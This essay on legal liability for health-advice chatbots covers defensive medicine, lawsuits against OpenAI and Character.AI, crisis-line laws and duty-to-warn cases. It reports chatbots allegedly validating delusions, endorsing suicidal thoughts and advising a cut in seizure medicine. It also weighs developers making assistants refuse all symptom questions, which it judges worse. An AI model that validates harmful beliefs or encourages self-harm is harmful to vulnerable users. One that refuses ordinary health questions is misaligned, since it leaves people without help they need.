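Surveys suggest that nearly all doctors practice defensive medicine, but these surveys often define it too broadly. *Comparison of accusations against physicians and the practice of defensive medicine*, a 2026 survey of 210 doctors, found that 199 reported at least one defensive practice. To protect themselves legally, 187 explained procedures in more detail, which was the most common practice and one that patients probably welcome. Half used imaging more often for legal reasons, 44% ordered extra tests, and 16% admitted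 patients to hospital without a medical reason.

The American military provides a better test, because active-duty members treated at military hospitals can't sue over negligent care. Their families can sue over treatment at the same hospitals, and everyone can sue over treatment at civilian ones. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared these groups, using closures of base hospitals that forced patients to get care elsewhere. They found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. According to the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, much of the difference seems to have come from fewer diagnostic tests.

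A 5% difference is smaller than one might expect from the surveys. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* cites a 2004 study that classified 13% of costs as at least partly defensive, but a doctor may order a test partly for legal protection and still have ordered it without the threat of a lawsuit. The extra tests could also be worthwhile despite the finding of no measurable harm. If a miss is hundreds of times as bad as a needless test, the tests could be justified even if they prevented too few misses for the study to detect.

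Liability could influence chatbots more strongly than it influenced these doctors. Military doctors don't pay damages themselves, because patients who are allowed to sue must sue the government. A doctor who orders a scan also has to fit it into a busy hospital and deal with the result, while an assistant can tell a million people to go to hospital without doing any of that work. But soldiers can't easily change hospitals, while users whom an assistant frightens for no reason may switch to a competitor.

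A developer can reduce its legal risk by making its assistant refuse to discuss symptoms at all, but this could be worse than giving extra warnings. The parent of a seriously ill child would get no help, and nobody would record the case as an error because a refusal is hard to classify as a false alarm or a missed danger.

### What chatbot makers are being sued for

American courts have not yet decided whether chatbot makers must pay for deaths that families blame on their products. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, brought the best-known case against OpenAI. A San Francisco court grouped twelve cases in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information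 on how to harm themselves. By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still learning whether the company can be held legally responsible.

In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit over her 14-year-old son's death go ahead against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users talk to invented characters. The company agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and similar ones before trial, and AI Productivity notes that a settlement sets no precedent. The company went bankrupt that October, which Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, links to both weak revenue and the lawsuits. A company with few assets can't pay for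 much of the harm it does, so the threat of a huge verdict may deter a struggling start-up less than a rich competitor.

Two newer lawsuits, both alleging missed dangers, are closer to the midnight fever. A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by parents whose daughter died after the chatbot allegedly planned how she should reduce her seizure medicine.

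False alarms can also lead to lawsuits if the result is bad enough. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. The plaintiffs in one of the suits over their deaths allege that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If that is true, the chatbot supported a false alarm. If a developer responded to the other cases by making its assistant quicker to agree that something is wrong, this kind of harm could become more likely.

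Many of these claims accuse the chatbot of encouraging harm, which is worse than misjudging an uncertain risk. A developer can reduce its liability for encouragement without sending more people to hospital. In eight suits filed in October 2026, state attorneys general instead claim mainly that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their examples include dangerous medical advice and failing to discourage suicide. A developer could answer that complaint partly by publishing how often its assistant misses dangers.

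### Crisis protocols and the European directive

Two American states have laws requiring some chatbot operators to respond to suicidal users. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, including by referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. The state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

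The European Union's Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people will have to prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when the technology makes it too hard to prove. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't count information itself as a product, so lawyers may still argue about whether bad advice makes a chatbot defective.

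| Rule | Penalty for a missed danger | Penalty for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Private suits if the operator breaks the protocol rules and someone is harmed | None specific to needless referrals |
| New York's companion law | State penalties for having no adequate protocol | None specific to needless referrals |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation if a defect causes injury | Compensation only if the alarm leads to injury or other covered damage, not for a wasted night |

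The one-sided penalties in California and New York may do little damage, because a needless referral to a crisis line takes a few seconds to read, and the threshold for showing one should be very low anyway. Starting in July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many referrals they made. Those counts alone won't be enough to judge whether a protocol works, since they would rise whether the chatbot caught more people in danger or showed the message to more people who didn't need it. Neither state's law deals with fevers, scams or medicines, and the same one-sided penalty would be much harder to defend if each warning sent someone to hospital.

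### Telling the police or a relative

The costs change again when the assistant's developer warns somebody other than the user. The leading American case on such warnings is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but soon let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later.

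California's Supreme Court held that when therapists conclude, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient is a serious danger to someone else, they must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or calling the police. The court accepted that therapists can't predict violence reliably and would give some needless warnings, but decided that the lives they might save justified this. Justice William Clark, dissenting, expected therapists to warn too often and patients to stop confiding in them, which could lead to more violence.

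Some evidence supports Clark's view. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted such duties, and estimated that mandatory ones raised homicides by 5%. Other differences between the states could explain part of that increase. California narrowed the duty in 1985. Therapists there are now liable only if a patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and they can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police.

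Courts must now decide whether anything similar applies to a chatbot's maker. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five pupils at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. The province sued in September. It claims that safety staff recommended contacting police and the company's leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

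OpenAI has asked a federal court in California to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits. It argues that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company makes a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and also says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). When British Columbia sued OpenAI, no court had ever applied such a duty to an AI company, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026).

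OpenAI also states in its filing that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). These figures could help the company in court, where hundreds of suggestions make a better defence than a few well-timed ones. A developer might therefore value warnings even when they have no effect on the user.

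OpenAI is hard to compare with a therapist because a therapist knows the patient, while OpenAI sees text from hundreds of millions of people, some of whom are writing novels. But OpenAI had already judged one account dangerous enough to ban, so it had a specific account to consider. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, ten of those users would go on to attack someone, and police could stop two of the ten if told. With these invented numbers, reporting every account would mean about 5,000 reports for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that trade to prevent a school shooting, but they might not if police arrived armed, or if frightened users stopped telling anyone about violent thoughts.

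The company can't leave this threshold to the user, whatever the true numbers are, because a false alarm harms the user while a miss harms strangers. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked for several weeks to protect his former girlfriend, who had requested the order, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. Locking an account by mistake does less harm than sending the police by mistake, so it makes sense at a lower probability of danger.

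When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, it said it would alert parents if a teenager seemed to be in acute distress. It admitted that some alerts would be false alarms and said it preferred those to silence. That preference is reasonable if the parent is likely to help. But if the teenager is afraid of the parent, an alert could do much more harm, whether or not it is correct.

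### Whether to penalise misses alone

Holding developers liable only for misses is easier to defend than the 100:1 example suggests. Without lawsuits, a developer might bear very little of the harm from misses, because they are rare and other users seldom hear about them. False alarms annoy customers immediately. If the developer bore 0.1% of the harm from misses and 2% of the harm from false alarms, the users' 10:1 ratio would become 1:2 for the developer, and the assistant would warn only when the risk was above 67%. Lawsuits that raised the developer's share of the harm from misses to 2% would make its ratio match the users'. Raising that share to 20% would make the ratio 100:1.

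The disagreement is therefore partly about facts. Supporters of liability can point out that many injured users never sue, so developers may still pay too little for misses. Critics can answer that a single verdict over a child's death may be enormous, and that customers don't punish every false alarm. Someone who has a needless operation may thank the assistant, and a stranger who waits longer in a crowded emergency department doesn't know whom to blame. In most tests of medical advice, chatbots leaned toward alarm, but nobody has shown that the law is the reason.

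Another reason to hold developers liable is to compensate families. After a missed danger, a family that has lost a child or must care for one with brain damage may need money, which is usually not the case when a false alarm costs them a night's sleep. But the payment a family needs may be larger or smaller than the payment that would give the developer the right incentive.

One way to restore the balance is to charge developers for false alarms. Chinese law partly does this in medicine, where *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* describes excessive treatment as a separate wrong that patients can sue over. The paper also links defensive medicine to an earlier Chinese rule that made hospitals prove they were not at fault. An assistant's users would hardly ever find it worth suing over one wasted night, but a regulator could audit a sample of conversations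 and charge the developer for needless urgent advice. If the developer bore 20% of the harm from each kind of error, it would face the same 10:1 ratio as its users. Every answer would also become riskier for the developer, which might then refuse more questions.

Another option is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a developer from liability if it meets certain conditions. The developer might have to state the risk, disclose the ratio it uses to weigh missed dangers against false alarms, and show that its estimates are calibrated. If its assistant told 10,000 parents that the risk was about 3%, and about 300 of the children turned out to be seriously ill, the parents of those 300 couldn't sue just because the advice was to wait. The developer would no longer have a reason to send all 10,000 to hospital. Users would also have less need to discount its warnings, because someone independent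 had checked the numbers behind them.

Calibration alone would be too weak a condition, because an assistant could meet it by quoting everyone the base rate. The developer would also have to show good discrimination, meaning that the assistant gives higher risk estimates to people who are in danger than to people who are not. It would have to show both separately for babies and adults, since an overestimate for one group can hide an underestimate for the other. This requires finding out what happened to users after they closed the chat, which developers rarely do and many users would find intrusive.

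The 300 families would have the strongest objection, because they would get nothing even though their children were seriously ill and the assistant had told them to wait. The United States faced a similar problem with vaccines, which injure a few people even when everyone is careful. Since the late 1980s, it has paid most of those people from a fund financed by a small tax on each dose. A fee on health conversations could fund payments to families in the same way, without making the developer's costs depend on whether its assistant said "go now".
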